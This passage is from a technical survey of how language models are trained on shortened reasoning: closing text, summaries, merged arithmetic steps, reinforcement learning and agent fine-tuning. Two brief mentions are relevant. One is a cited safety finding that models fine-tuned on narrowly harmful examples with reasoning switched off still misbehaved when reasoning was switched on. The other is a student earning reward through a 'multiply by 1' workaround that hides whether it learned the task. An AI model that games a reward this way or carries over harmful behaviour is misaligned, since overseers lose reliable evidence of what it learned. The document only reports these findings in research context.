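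That way of counting exposed a problem with the cuts. Students whose reasoning stopped early wrote longer text afterwards, which undermined the saving.

The likely reason is that the student still had to solve the problem. In its training examples, the closing text follows a finished trace and only has to report the solution. When the trace is cut short, there may be no solution to report, but the closing text has no length limit, and the student has learned to write worked steps there. In Chen and colleagues' data, an early cut would usually fall before the first correct derivation.

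In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary instruction-following model a reasoning model's successful trace, one step at a time, until it solved the problem. It needed a median of 33% of the trace on easier problems and 61% on harder ones. In a separate test, they made reasoning models skip the trace by filling the reasoning block with a sentence saying that the thinking was over. On hard problems, these models still beat ordinary models built from the same base by up to seven points, while using only slightly more tokens. Evidently, a visible solution can contain much of the reasoning.

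Training can also prepare a student to answer from truncated reasoning. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the student truncated reasoning and trains it to match a frozen teacher's probabilities for the answer. After this training, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning were more accurate on all the datasets tested when limited to fewer than about 512 tokens of reasoning. At the largest token limits, their accuracy was about the same as before. Truncation therefore seems to hurt accuracy partly because models are trained on complete traces.

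### Removing the trace in stages

Heddaya and colleagues' second approach follows a method introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). That paper's premise is that intermediate steps give the student more to learn from in training and also serve as a scratchpad in use. The method gradually removes the steps, with the aim of keeping the training benefit while giving up the scratchpad.

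The paper's example is 12 × 34, with every number written ones digit first. The question appears as "2 1 × 4 3", the trace as "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360) and the answer as "8 0 4" (408). At stage $s$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log p_\theta(r^{(s)}, a \mid x)$$

where $r^{(s)}$ is the part of the trace that remains. At stage 0, this is all six tokens. By stage 6 nothing remains, and the student has to go straight from the question to the answer. Each stage continues from the student that the last one produced, so it has to take over only a little more of the calculation at a time.

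There is some theoretical support for this. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) cites evidence that such a curriculum can lead a network to internal representations that direct training rarely finds. It compares this with earlier work on hidden parity, a task in which a network must learn whether an unknown subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. A well-chosen curriculum lets a small network learn this task despite computational limits on ordinary training. But the paper also observes that internalised reasoning generalises poorly to problems unlike those in training, and cites the same finding in arithmetic by Lin and colleagues in 2025.

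Heddaya and colleagues found little benefit from gradual removal on competition mathematics, a result they connect to the length and diversity of the traces. In the multiplication example, a given position in the trace always holds the same kind of quantity, so the student can learn to compute it internally once the token is gone. Competition traces have no common layout, so the next piece removed may be a substitution in one problem and an abandoned idea in another. They also contain far more dependent steps than a small multiplication, and a single pass through the network can perform only a limited number of them.

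### Learning from the closing text

Closing text gave the best balance of accuracy and token count among all the shortened targets Heddaya and colleagues tried. It beat generic summaries at matched token budgets.

This seems to conflict with another result from Chen and colleagues. When they masked the prompt and the trace, so that only the closing text counted towards the loss, their students did worse than with any other choice of tokens. But the student's task was different. If $e$ is the closing text, Chen and colleagues' students minimised

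$$-\log p_\theta(e \mid x, r)$$

while a student that trains on closing text in place of the trace minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(e \mid x)$$

In the first case, the trace $r$ is in the input, so the student only learns to report the solution it contains. The student is never trained to write a trace, though it has to write one at inference. In the second case, the student must produce the steps of the solution from the question alone, so it learns much more from the same few hundred tokens.

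Jiang and colleagues tested closing text on smaller students, Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version. Their reasoning teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and their ordinary teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model. They also barred the reasoning teacher from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively" to get a more direct trace. Each student trained for two epochs. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics tests and then on AIME25 alone, one of the hardest.

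| Target | Average, base student | Average, instruct student | AIME25, base student | AIME25, instruct student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and closing text | 20.1 | 20.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Trace without reconsideration | 21.9 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Closing text only | 21.4 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning teacher's solution, trace skipped | 23.4 | 24.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary teacher's solution | 26.7 | 26.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

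Training on the closing text gave scores about 1.4 points higher on average than training on full traces. Solutions that the same teacher wrote without a trace were even better targets. A teacher that skips the trace has to put its working into the solution, which could make the solution easier to learn from, whereas one that has just worked through the problem can state the result without deriving it again. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The ordinary teacher's solutions were the best targets, perhaps because it writes more like the students. Li and colleagues suspected the same in their comparison of long and short solutions.

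The choice of problems favours short targets. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 6,445 problems, out of 7,500, for which every way of prompting the teachers produced a correct solution. This removes many of the problems that need a long trace for a correct solution. Even so, full traces gave the highest scores on AIME25 for both students. This is only weak evidence that closing text omits something useful for hard problems, because the scores are low and vary a lot between attempts, and full traces and closing text tied on AIME24.

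Jiang and colleagues then reversed the order of gradual removal, training on short solutions first and longer reasoning later. In the first stage, the student learned from the ordinary teacher's solutions, except on the hardest problems, where it learned from the reasoning teacher's solutions without traces. The second stage used the reasoning teacher's solutions alone for the easier problems and added traces without reconsideration for the hardest. The base student reached 28.4%, up from 26.7% with the ordinary teacher's solutions alone. However, it reached 27.7% when the second stage had no traces, so the traces added only 0.7 points of the 1.7-point gain. The rest may come from mixing the two teachers' solutions or from more training.

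### A summary in front of the answer

A developer could also keep the teacher's closing text and add a summary of the trace to it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this on a much larger scale in *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*. They collected about 1.3 million prompts on mathematics, programming, science and general tasks, and trained Qwen2.5-32B for three epochs on each of four sets of responses.

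The first set consisted of the responses that came with the public datasets. The second used only the closing text from DeepSeek-R1. For the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct summarised R1's trace, and the researchers placed this summary directly before R1's closing text. The fourth came from DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate trace. The table gives scores in percent, except for MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10. HumanEval tests programming and MMLU tests general knowledge.

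| Training responses | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 34.3 | 83.7 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
| R1 closing text | 40.3 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 7.6 |
| Summary and R1 closing text | 47.7 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 61.2 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 responses | 47.9 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 8.2 |

Training on R1's closing text alone gave better results in mathematics, programming and science than training on the original responses. Adding the summary raised the GPQA score by another 7.4 points, or about 15 questions. Wang and colleagues think that R1's closing text is often too terse because the detailed steps are in the trace. The summary restores some of those steps, and the student learns to write them before it answers.

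The same change cut the IFEval score by 15.7 points. Wang and colleagues blame the altered format, which is plausible because the strict scoring they used counts a response only if it meets every instruction in the prompt. If a user asks for exactly two sentences or for nothing but a list, R1's closing text may comply, but adding a summary paragraph before it breaks the instruction. The training data would then contain many examples of ignoring such instructions. A separate reasoning block might avoid the problem, because a program can remove the block before it checks the response.

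The small summariser is a second possible cause. It had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than R1 or the student, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its summaries may lose detail. As they describe it, the summariser also received only the trace, so it could miss a format requirement that the trace didn't mention. But if poor summaries were the main problem, the score would probably have fallen on GPQA's difficult science questions, and it rose. Poor summaries more plausibly explain the smaller losses on the other tests, such as the 4.9 points on HumanEval, though putting a paragraph of prose before the code may also have caused trouble there. Scoring only the text after the summary would show how much of the IFEval loss is due to format, and repeating the training with a stronger summariser would test whether poor summaries contributed.

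The student trained on DeepSeek-V3 responses matched the one trained on summaries on GPQA, without the loss on IFEval. A student can therefore get the same benefit from a response that one model writes as a whole, with the working included. But V3 is a different teacher, and training on its responses led to a much lower MMLU score, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

### Who should write the short text

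Together, Heddaya and colleagues' results and Wang and colleagues' favour using the teacher's own closing text as the target, provided that it contains the reasoning steps. A closing answer to a competition problem usually includes a derivation, and on those problems the teacher's text was a better target than a generic summary. In Wang and colleagues' wider range of tasks, R1's closing text seems to have left out steps that the student needed for GPQA, and even a small model's summary supplied enough of them to help. Wang and colleagues suggest prompting the teacher to include concise reasoning in its answer, which would keep the text in a single format, but they did not test this.

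The evidence about authorship is indirect because a closing explanation and a generic summary differ in purpose and form as well as in who wrote them. Yu and colleagues' results with LS-Mixture show that the instructions for shortening a trace can matter a great deal. A more direct test would have the teacher and a second model each write a worked solution from the same trace, to the same length and with the same instructions.

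Text from a strong teacher can also be a poor target when most of the reasoning stays hidden. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, a student completed 41.5% of website tasks after training on the usual teacher's data, but only 24.4% after training on data from Gemini 3 Pro with a high thinking budget. The visible reasoning was no longer than in the usual data. The paper attributes the drop to the teacher doing more of its thinking internally and writing out only a condensed version, which left the student with less to learn from.

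The recommendation also depends on the student, since neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Qwen2.5-32B wrote long traces to begin with. A student that already writes them may lose the ability when it trains on responses without traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines this problem. One method it compares fills in the missing reasoning with concise summaries by GPT-5 mini, which saw both the question and the correct response. These post-hoc rationales can contain the kind of hints that harmed Ye and colleagues' recommender.

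## Why merged steps are harder to learn

A summariser may drop a false start, leave out a check or merge two calculations into one. Experiments on natural traces can't easily separate the effects of these changes. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of merging calculations. A program writes the arithmetic questions and their reasoning, so every target is correct and the researchers know exactly what it leaves out.

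### Three ways to write a chain

One of their problems starts with 1 whelk. The number of celery is 3 times the number of whelks, the number of cats is 4 times the number of celery, the number of harps is 2 times the number of cats, and the number of chairs is the number of harps minus 1. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Twice 12 is 24, which becomes 1, so the values are 1, 3, 12, 1 and 0. The modulus keeps the numbers small however long the chain gets, and a random guess is right one time in 23, or 4.3%. The question lists the relations in shuffled order among irrelevant quantities, so the student has to find each relation as well as do the arithmetic.

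Let $s_0$ be the starting value and $f_1$ to $f_4$ the four operations. Explicit reasoning records every operation and its result, beginning with $s_1 = f_1(s_0)$. Composed reasoning writes several operations as one step and gives only the final result, as in $s_2 = f_2(f_1(s_0))$. Implicit reasoning writes only the last operation of each group, so $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$ appears but the calculation of $s_1$ doesn't. The compression granularity $g$ is the number of operations that each step covers:

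$$\text{operations} = g \times \text{steps}$$

The table shows the four operations in each format, without the variable names that the real targets include. Each number or sign counts as one symbol.

| Format | $g$ | Steps | Text | Symbols | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 | 4 | 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Composed | 2 | 2 | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 | 14 | 0.7 |
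| Implicit | 2 | 2 | 3 × 4 = 12; 1 − 1 = 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Composed | 4 | 1 | 1 × 3 × 4 × 2 − 1 = 0 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Implicit | 4 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 | 0.25 |

Granularity and compression ratio measure different things. The cinema summary has a ratio of 0.25 but a granularity of 1, because it keeps both calculations and removes only the false start and the checks. A Composed version would be "14 × 9 − 38 = 88", and an Implicit version would be "126 − 38 = 88".

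The two compressed formats also leave different work unwritten. With Composed steps, the student writes "× 3 × 4" before it calculates, so it has already found the relations, but it must do both multiplications to produce the 12. With Implicit steps at $g = 2$, every value still appears somewhere in the text, and the student does one operation at a time, but it must find and apply the first relation before it can write the 3. At $g = 4$, it must work out 1 × 3 × 4 × 2 before it writes anything.

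### Coarser steps need more examples

Matsutani and colleagues trained eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on problems with 8, 16 and 24 operations. Each student saw up to 768,000 examples once, over 16,000 updates. The tests had 336 problems at each length from 32 to 104 operations, in steps of 8. All the training and test lengths are multiples of 8, so they divide evenly into groups of two or four. A student can solve the longer problems by repeating a step it has learned properly, but it will fail if it has only learned what short solutions look like.

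With both Composed and Implicit targets, students of every size needed more updates to reach a given accuracy when each step covered more operations. Every update used new examples, so they also needed more data.

Merged steps may be harder to learn because there are many more of them. In the published examples, each operation adds, subtracts or multiplies by a number from 1 to 4, which gives 12 possible operations. With 23 possible inputs, there are 276 different single steps, $12^2 \times 23 = 3{,}312$ different pairs and $12^4 \times 23 = 476{,}928$ different groups of four. A set of 6,000 examples contains about 96,000 operations, enough to show each single step about 350 times and each pair about 14 times on average. It has only 24,000 groups of four, so it covers at most about 5% of them. A student may find regularities and not need to see every case, but it still has much more to learn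 from the same number of examples.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, derived a similar cost mathematically for hidden parity, with the bits written as 1 or −1 so that the answer is a product. A written chain multiplies two values at a time. If it skips a layer of products, the next value depends on four inputs jointly, and any three of them reveal nothing about it. When a value depends on $r$ others in a context of $m$, the useful training signal shrinks in proportion to $m^{-r}$, and the number of examples needed is

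$$n = \Omega\!\left(m^{2(r-1)} \log \frac{m}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $m = 16$, going from two values to four raises the first factor from 256 to about 17 million.

The proof concerns a simplified network with one attention layer, and parity is an extreme case because nothing in the input identifies the relevant values. The proof fits Implicit steps better than Composed ones, which name the operations to combine. Using 23 as the modulus may also have made merging harder. *Learning through Internalization* trained small networks to add long lists of numbers modulo $n$ while gradually removing the running totals. The networks succeeded less often when $n$ was prime, and 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. For a modulus such as 12, a network can track the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately and combine them at the end, but a prime such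 as 23 can't be split this way.

With enough training, students can learn merged steps well. The table shows percent accuracy from a check in which Matsutani and colleagues sampled each student's answers five times.

| Student | Format | 32 operations | 64 operations | 96 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Explicit | 99.8 | 96.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Composed | 99.9 | 97.7 | 92.3 |
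| Qwen2.5-3B | Implicit | 99.9 | 97.6 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explicit | 100.0 | 99.6 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Composed | 100.0 | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Implicit | 99.0 | 96.5 | 81.6 |

At 96 operations, the Llama student scored 11 points higher with Composed steps than with Explicit ones. Merging makes each step harder but leaves fewer steps in which to make a mistake, and for this student, having fewer steps evidently mattered more on the longest problems.

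### New examples or more passes

Developers with little data usually train on it several times. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by training the two 3-billion-parameter students on either 384,000 examples seen once or 6,000 examples seen 64 times. Both take 8,000 updates. Varied data worked better than repetition for Composed and Implicit targets, by a larger margin than for Explicit ones. This fits the count above, since repeating the 6,000 examples adds no new combinations of operations.

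The researchers also compared 64 passes over the 6,000 examples with a single pass. The extra passes improved accuracy with Composed targets but lowered it with Implicit ones. After the repeated training, students still did well on problems as long as those in training, but accuracy fell as the problems got longer, most of all with Implicit targets. The researchers suspect that memorisation is the cause. A Composed step shows which operations turned 1 into 12, so each pass is another chance to learn the calculation. An Implicit target doesn't show where the 3 came from, and a student that sees the same example 64 times can memorise it.

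Kopiczko and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained students repeatedly on full traces. Their students stopped improving once they could predict nearly every token of the training set. Traces that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as correct ones. Repetition therefore seems to have taught those students to continue and finish a long trace, using steps they could mostly do already. The arithmetic students had to learn the steps themselves, and merging made the set of possible steps much larger. Training on summaries could resemble either case, depending on whether the student can already do the reasoning that each sentence of the summary covers.

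### An operation left over

In the experiments so far, every problem divided evenly into groups. Matsutani and colleagues then tested students trained on 384,000 examples with $g = 2$ on problems with an odd number of operations, from 25 to 103, so that one operation was left over after pairing. The students could solve long problems with an even number of operations, but did little better than chance on odd ones. They had seen every operation many times, but only in pairs, and fine-tuning had not taught them to use one alone.

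The student models did learn to solve problems with an odd number of operations after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including problems far longer than those they had trained on. They trained on problems with 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations, making eight attempts at each, and no example showed a single operation as a step.

The length of the students' answers gives a clue to how this happened. It rose sharply when rewards began to improve and then fell again, but not when the students practised on even totals. Matsutani and colleagues think the students first wrote out single operations throughout, then went back to pairs and kept a single operation for the end.

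On a 25-operation problem that reaches 10 after twelve pairs, the Qwen student trained on Composed steps finishes with "10 + 2 = 12", while the Llama student writes "10 × 1 + 2 = 12". Multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result, but it turns the last operation into a pair. This workaround earns the same reward as a true single step, so a correct answer on a problem with an odd number of operations doesn't prove that the student has learned to separate the operations.

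Rewards began to rise after fewer updates for students trained on Implicit steps than for those trained on Composed steps. The Composed students were also more likely to keep using their format. The formats themselves may also explain the difference. An Implicit step already contains one written operation, so "10 + 2 = 12" looks like any other step, with the previous result as its first number. For students trained on Composed steps, a step with a single operation is new.

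### A summary as a starting point

These results suggest that some of what a summary hides can be recovered in later training. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, set out two conditions for this. The student must sometimes take the missing step of its own accord, and attempts that include it must succeed more often than attempts that don't. If $q$ is the share of attempts with the step, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the success rates with and without it, then its share among successful attempts exceeds $q$ by

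$$\frac{q(1-q)(R_1 - R_0)}{qR_1 + (1-q)R_0}$$

Suppose a student writes a single operation in 1% of its attempts at odd problems, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts but only 4% of the rest. The step then appears in about 19% of the successful attempts, and training on those attempts makes it much more common. If the student never writes such a step, $q$ is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

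This helps explain why the control students in the arithmetic experiment, which were fine-tuned on bare answers, gained nothing from reinforcement learning. They had not learned to write steps of any kind. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly reports that when the reward signal was scarce or noisy, Llama learned substantially from reinforcement learning only if it had first been fine-tuned on explicit reasoning traces.

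Kong and colleagues tested their account on functions that transform text strings. A model fine-tuned on tasks that apply three functions in a row scored 4.8% on new tasks with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and on three-function tasks to 42.6%. Training only on three-function tasks also improved accuracy on single functions, by 43.7%. However, the fine-tuning traces were ordinary worked reasoning, so they probably showed each function as a separate step. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reuse parts of a longer chain, but it is weaker evidence that a model can recover parts missing from the text.

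A missing skill was harder to make up for. When Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 functions out of fine-tuning but included them in reinforcement learning, accuracy on new three-function tasks ended at 36%, compared with 55% when fine-tuning covered all 24. A summary that merges familiar operations is therefore probably a better starting point than one that omits a method.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reinforcement learning did little for models fine-tuned directly on combined skills. Their questions require both memorised facts and facts given in the prompt. One example asks for the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. Some models learned the combined task directly, and others first learned to use the two kinds of fact separately. When both groups started reinforcement learning at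 similar accuracy, the models that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled their scores, while the others barely improved.

The choice of practice problems may account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues drew the combined questions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same pool, so students trained on these questions could earn rewards with the habits they already had. On odd arithmetic problems, the old habit nearly always fails, so reinforcement learning can favour a new one. Kong and colleagues likewise got the best results when the two stages used different combinations of functions, and the worst when fine-tuning had already covered everything in reinforcement learning. So after fine-tuning on summaries, it probably makes sense to use reinforcement learning on problems that the summaries' large steps don't fit. Extra-CoT's student regained its lost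 accuracy on MATH500 through reinforcement learning, which shows that such a recovery is possible outside artificial tasks.

### Rewritten mathematics solutions

Matsutani and colleagues also tried the formats on 5,586 of the harder training problems from MATH, a set of competition questions with written solutions. Qwen3.5-Flash rewrote each solution to between a third and a sixth of its length. For the Composed version, the researchers told it to merge adjacent steps but keep the main derivation visible. For the Implicit version, they told it to leave out routine algebra and keep the setup, the decisive transitions and the answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original solutions or on one kind of rewrite, and tested it after half an epoch, one epoch and two epochs. Qwen2.5-7B needed more training with either kind of rewrite than with the originals.

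This result is in the same direction as the arithmetic results, but the test is much looser. Nobody controlled how many operations each rewritten step covers, and the two sets of instructions overlap. The second-epoch comparison uses repeated examples. The rewrites also contain fewer tokens, so a student has less text to learn from after the same number of updates and might need more training even if merged steps were no harder to learn.

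Irregular omissions could add to the difficulty. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) randomly deleted steps from the training chains for artificial tasks such as counting the paths through a sequence. Students trained on chains with only 30–50% of their steps did worse on problems of unfamiliar length. In the arithmetic experiment, the student can always predict how many operations to merge, but with random deletions it can't predict how far ahead the next written step will be. A summariser that skips seemingly routine steps may leave similarly uneven gaps.

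### From arithmetic chains to real traces

In the arithmetic chains, every operation is necessary and correct, and each depends only on the one before. But traces from reasoning models contain many steps a student doesn't need. *ExpThink* (2026) used reinforcement learning to cut a model's traces from an average of 218 steps to 81 while improving accuracy. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its 74% accuracy when 80% of its steps were removed, chosen because the model could easily predict them. A summariser can therefore shorten a real trace considerably before it has to merge steps the answer depends on. The arithmetic results show the harm done by shortening it further.

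Merged steps are harder to learn in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues measured how strongly combinations of words in a question predict its answer. In everyday knowledge questions, a few words were often enough. A model can go from "Louvre" to "Europe" without the intermediate steps of Paris and France, because the two words are directly associated. Early student models learned QuaRel's physical comparisons from shuffled keywords for much the same reason. In school mathematics, the answer depended more on combinations of several quantities, so skipping a step forces the student to handle them all at once. Griot and colleagues' truncated traces failed mainly in mathematics.

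Rewriting a chain can also change the order of its steps. In a separate test, Matsutani and colleagues trained students on solutions that work forwards, work backwards from the target, or solve separate parts and then combine them. Students learned to solve longer problems with the first two orders, though working backwards took more data. They failed on longer problems with the third, perhaps because they had to keep track of several unfinished results. A summary that rearranges a solution into a set of partial results might therefore be harder to learn from, even if it leaves nothing out.

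Matsutani and colleagues exclude search and correction from the experiment. On natural tasks, the accuracy gap between training on full traces and training on summaries could come from merged steps, from the lack of examples of recovering from mistakes, or from both. More varied summaries should narrow only the part of the gap that comes from merging.

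## Short summaries for training agents

When a summary leaves out a step of a calculation, the student has to do that step without writing it down. An agent can leave much of the work to other programs, because it can issue a command and get the result back as text before its next turn. In *CoT-Proxy* (November 2026), Kopiczko and colleagues trained agents on summaries of a sentence or two about each decision, which worked at least as well as the teacher's full traces.

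They used two tests, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to carry out a user's requests in simulated everyday apps, such as a music service or a payment app. The average task takes 45 calls to 10 different functions (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Simulate to Generalize*). In SWE-bench Verified, the agent uses shell commands to fix reported bugs in real software repositories.

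The students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, were already reasoning models that handle single questions well, but before training they completed only 7.3% and 11.5% of AppWorld's 168 test tasks. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 60.7%. To produce training data for AppWorld, the teacher attempted each of 90 other tasks three times. The researchers used all 270 records, apparently including failed attempts.

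### Three targets for one turn

The table shows an invented turn in the three layouts that Kopiczko and colleagues compared. The user has asked which of the artists they follow has the most followers, and the agent has just received the list of those artists. Each layout ends with the same command, a few lines of code that look up every artist and compare their follower counts.

| Target | Inside the reasoning block | Between the block and the command |
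|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The user wants the most followed artist. I have the artists they follow, but the list gives only names and IDs. I can look up each one to get a follower count, then take the highest. | (nothing) |
| Action only | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Summary | (nothing) | The list has no follower counts. Look up each artist and compare. |

With a full trace, the loss covers the reasoning and the command. In the other two layouts, the empty block is part of the student's input, and the loss covers only what follows. Earlier turns in the same record have the same layout, so the teacher's reasoning can't reach the student through the history. The researchers also deleted any other text the teacher wrote around its commands.

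When used, every student gets only the opening marker of the reasoning block and writes its own reasoning before it acts. A student trained on actions or summaries therefore works in a format it never saw in training. Earlier safety research gave some reason to expect this to work, because models trained on narrowly harmful examples with their reasoning switched off still misbehaved when it was switched back on. Kopiczko and colleagues wanted to know whether useful behaviour carries over in the same way.

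### The replay penalty

Fine-tuning on a few hundred records can damage abilities the student already has. To limit this, the training loss has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid h_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual loss over the set $T$ of counted positions in the teacher's records, where $h_i$ is the text before token $y_i$. The second covers the positions $P$ in a set of replay examples, which are 1,000 responses that the student wrote before training to prompts about mathematics, conversation and following instructions. At each position, it compares the probabilities $p_0$ from the untrained student with the current ones:

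$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$ and is zero if training has not changed their probabilities. If the untrained student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.51. Each update combines 17 of the teacher's records with three replay examples.

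The penalty helped most when the student was trained on full traces. The 4B student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 74.7% to 68.9% without the penalty, but only to 74.2% with it. Training on the other two targets lowered the score less, even without the penalty. Success on AppWorld was also slightly higher with the penalty for all three targets, but the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

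The replay examples have to come from other kinds of task, because otherwise the penalty preserves the behaviour that the training is meant to change. When Kopiczko and colleagues instead used the untrained student's own attempts at AppWorld tasks, the student trained on summaries fell from 34.5% to 8.3%, and the one trained on actions alone ended with the score it had started with.

### Results with an open teacher

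The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Student | Training target | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 7.3 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
| | Full trace | 29.2 ± 3.3 | 3.9 ± 0.8 |
| | Action only | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |
| | Summary | 34.5 ± 3.7 | 15.1 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | No training | 11.5 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 0.2 |
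| | Full trace | 27.8 ± 5.9 | 21.1 ± 2.3 |
| | Action only | 25.4 ± 2.7 | 14.3 ± 0.8 |
| | Summary | 29.8 ± 6.8 | 21.7 ± 0.8 |

Summaries have the highest mean in every column, but their lead over full traces is clear only for the 4B student on SWE-bench, where it is 11.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 13.5). For the same student on AppWorld, the lead is 5.4 points (−0.8 to 11.5), so there may be no real difference. The 32B student's results on AppWorld show no clear difference among the three targets. On SWE-bench, it did equally well with summaries and full traces, and about seven points worse with actions alone.

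A limit on the total tokens per task may have hurt the students trained on full traces. On AppWorld, the 4B student trained on full traces ran out of tokens on 20% of tasks and the 32B student on 35%, compared with at most 10% for the other trained students. But the 4B student trained on summaries ran out on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks and still scored highest there, so a higher limit wouldn't necessarily favour full traces.

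### What the summariser sees

The summariser reads only the teacher's reasoning for one turn, not the task, the command, the result or the outcome of the attempt. This keeps it from inventing reasons for the command, but the summary can still miss what led to the command if the teacher's reasoning omits it.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested several sources of summaries on AppWorld with the 4B student.

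| Summary | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| By Qwen3.6-27B, from the teacher's reasoning | 34.5 ± 3.7 |
| By Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from the teacher's reasoning | 36.9 ± 3.1 |
| By Qwen3-1.7B, from the teacher's reasoning | 27.6 ± 2.1 |
| By Qwen3.6-27B, from the task, the last result and the command | 29.0 ± 2.2 |
| By Qwen3.6-27B, moved to random other turns | 23.0 ± 3.5 |
| None | 17.9 ± 1.6 |

A summariser the same size as the student was good enough, and it took 0.08 GPU-hours, compared with 7.5 for the larger model. The larger model used nearly all of that time to generate its own reasoning, about 1,500 tokens for each 28-token summary. The smallest summariser failed the form checks more often and left 12% of turns without a summary.

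Moving the summaries to other turns removed most of their benefit on AppWorld and all of it on SWE-bench, so the student evidently learns from the information each summary contains about the current decision. Wadhwa and colleagues' students improved when trained on scrambled rationales, but those rationales still contained the right words for each question.

The explanations written from the command, which are post-hoc rationales, kept about two-thirds of the benefit. Such rationales harmed Ye and colleagues' recommender, which couldn't reproduce the hints in them. But an agent's next command usually follows from the task and the last result, so its explanation is less likely to depend on hidden information. The agent also doesn't have to write the explanation when it is deployed.

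### How the students reason afterwards

The next table describes the 4B student's reasoning on AppWorld after each kind of training. The figures for wording cover the first two turns of each task.

| Training target | Median tokens per turn | Median tokens, first turn | Opens with "Okay" | Contains "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 541 | 4,739 | 100% | 98% |
| Full trace | 70 | 180–192 | 0% | 5% |
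| Action only | 219 | 4,601 | 100% | 90% |
| Summary | 49 | 976–2,399 | 86% | 77% |

The student trained on full traces adopted the teacher's style. It opened 85% of its early reasoning blocks with "The user", as the teacher usually does. The other two students kept their own wording because their loss never covered the teacher's reasoning. The replay penalty may have helped them keep it, but it can't be the main cause, since the student trained on full traces had the same penalty and still changed its style.

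Length was less stable. After training on summaries, the student's median reasoning block was even shorter than the teacher's 66 tokens, though the student still reasoned at length at the start of a task. When Kopiczko and colleagues switched off reasoning for the 32B student trained on summaries, its SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%, while the untrained model lost less than two points.

The student trained on summaries never wrote one on AppWorld. In training, a summary always followed an empty reasoning block, but in use the block contains reasoning, so the student goes straight from that reasoning to the command. The summaries therefore help by changing the student's parameters, as the rationales did in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment with separate targets.

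### Moving the summary into the block

Kopiczko and colleagues also put the same summaries inside the reasoning block, in place of the teacher's trace. The 4B student then completed 23.4 ± 3.6% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 34.5% when the summaries were outside the block and 29.2% with full traces. Training with summaries inside the block teaches the student to reason for only a sentence or two before acting, whereas a student trained with them outside can still reason as it did before.

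Text outside the block doesn't help by itself. When the researchers kept the teacher's ordinary commentary around each command, the student trained on actions dropped to 4.6%, below its starting point, and the one trained on summaries dropped to 24.6%. The student may be more likely to imitate the commentary in use because it lacks the tags that mark a summary, but this explanation is untested.

### Training on actions alone

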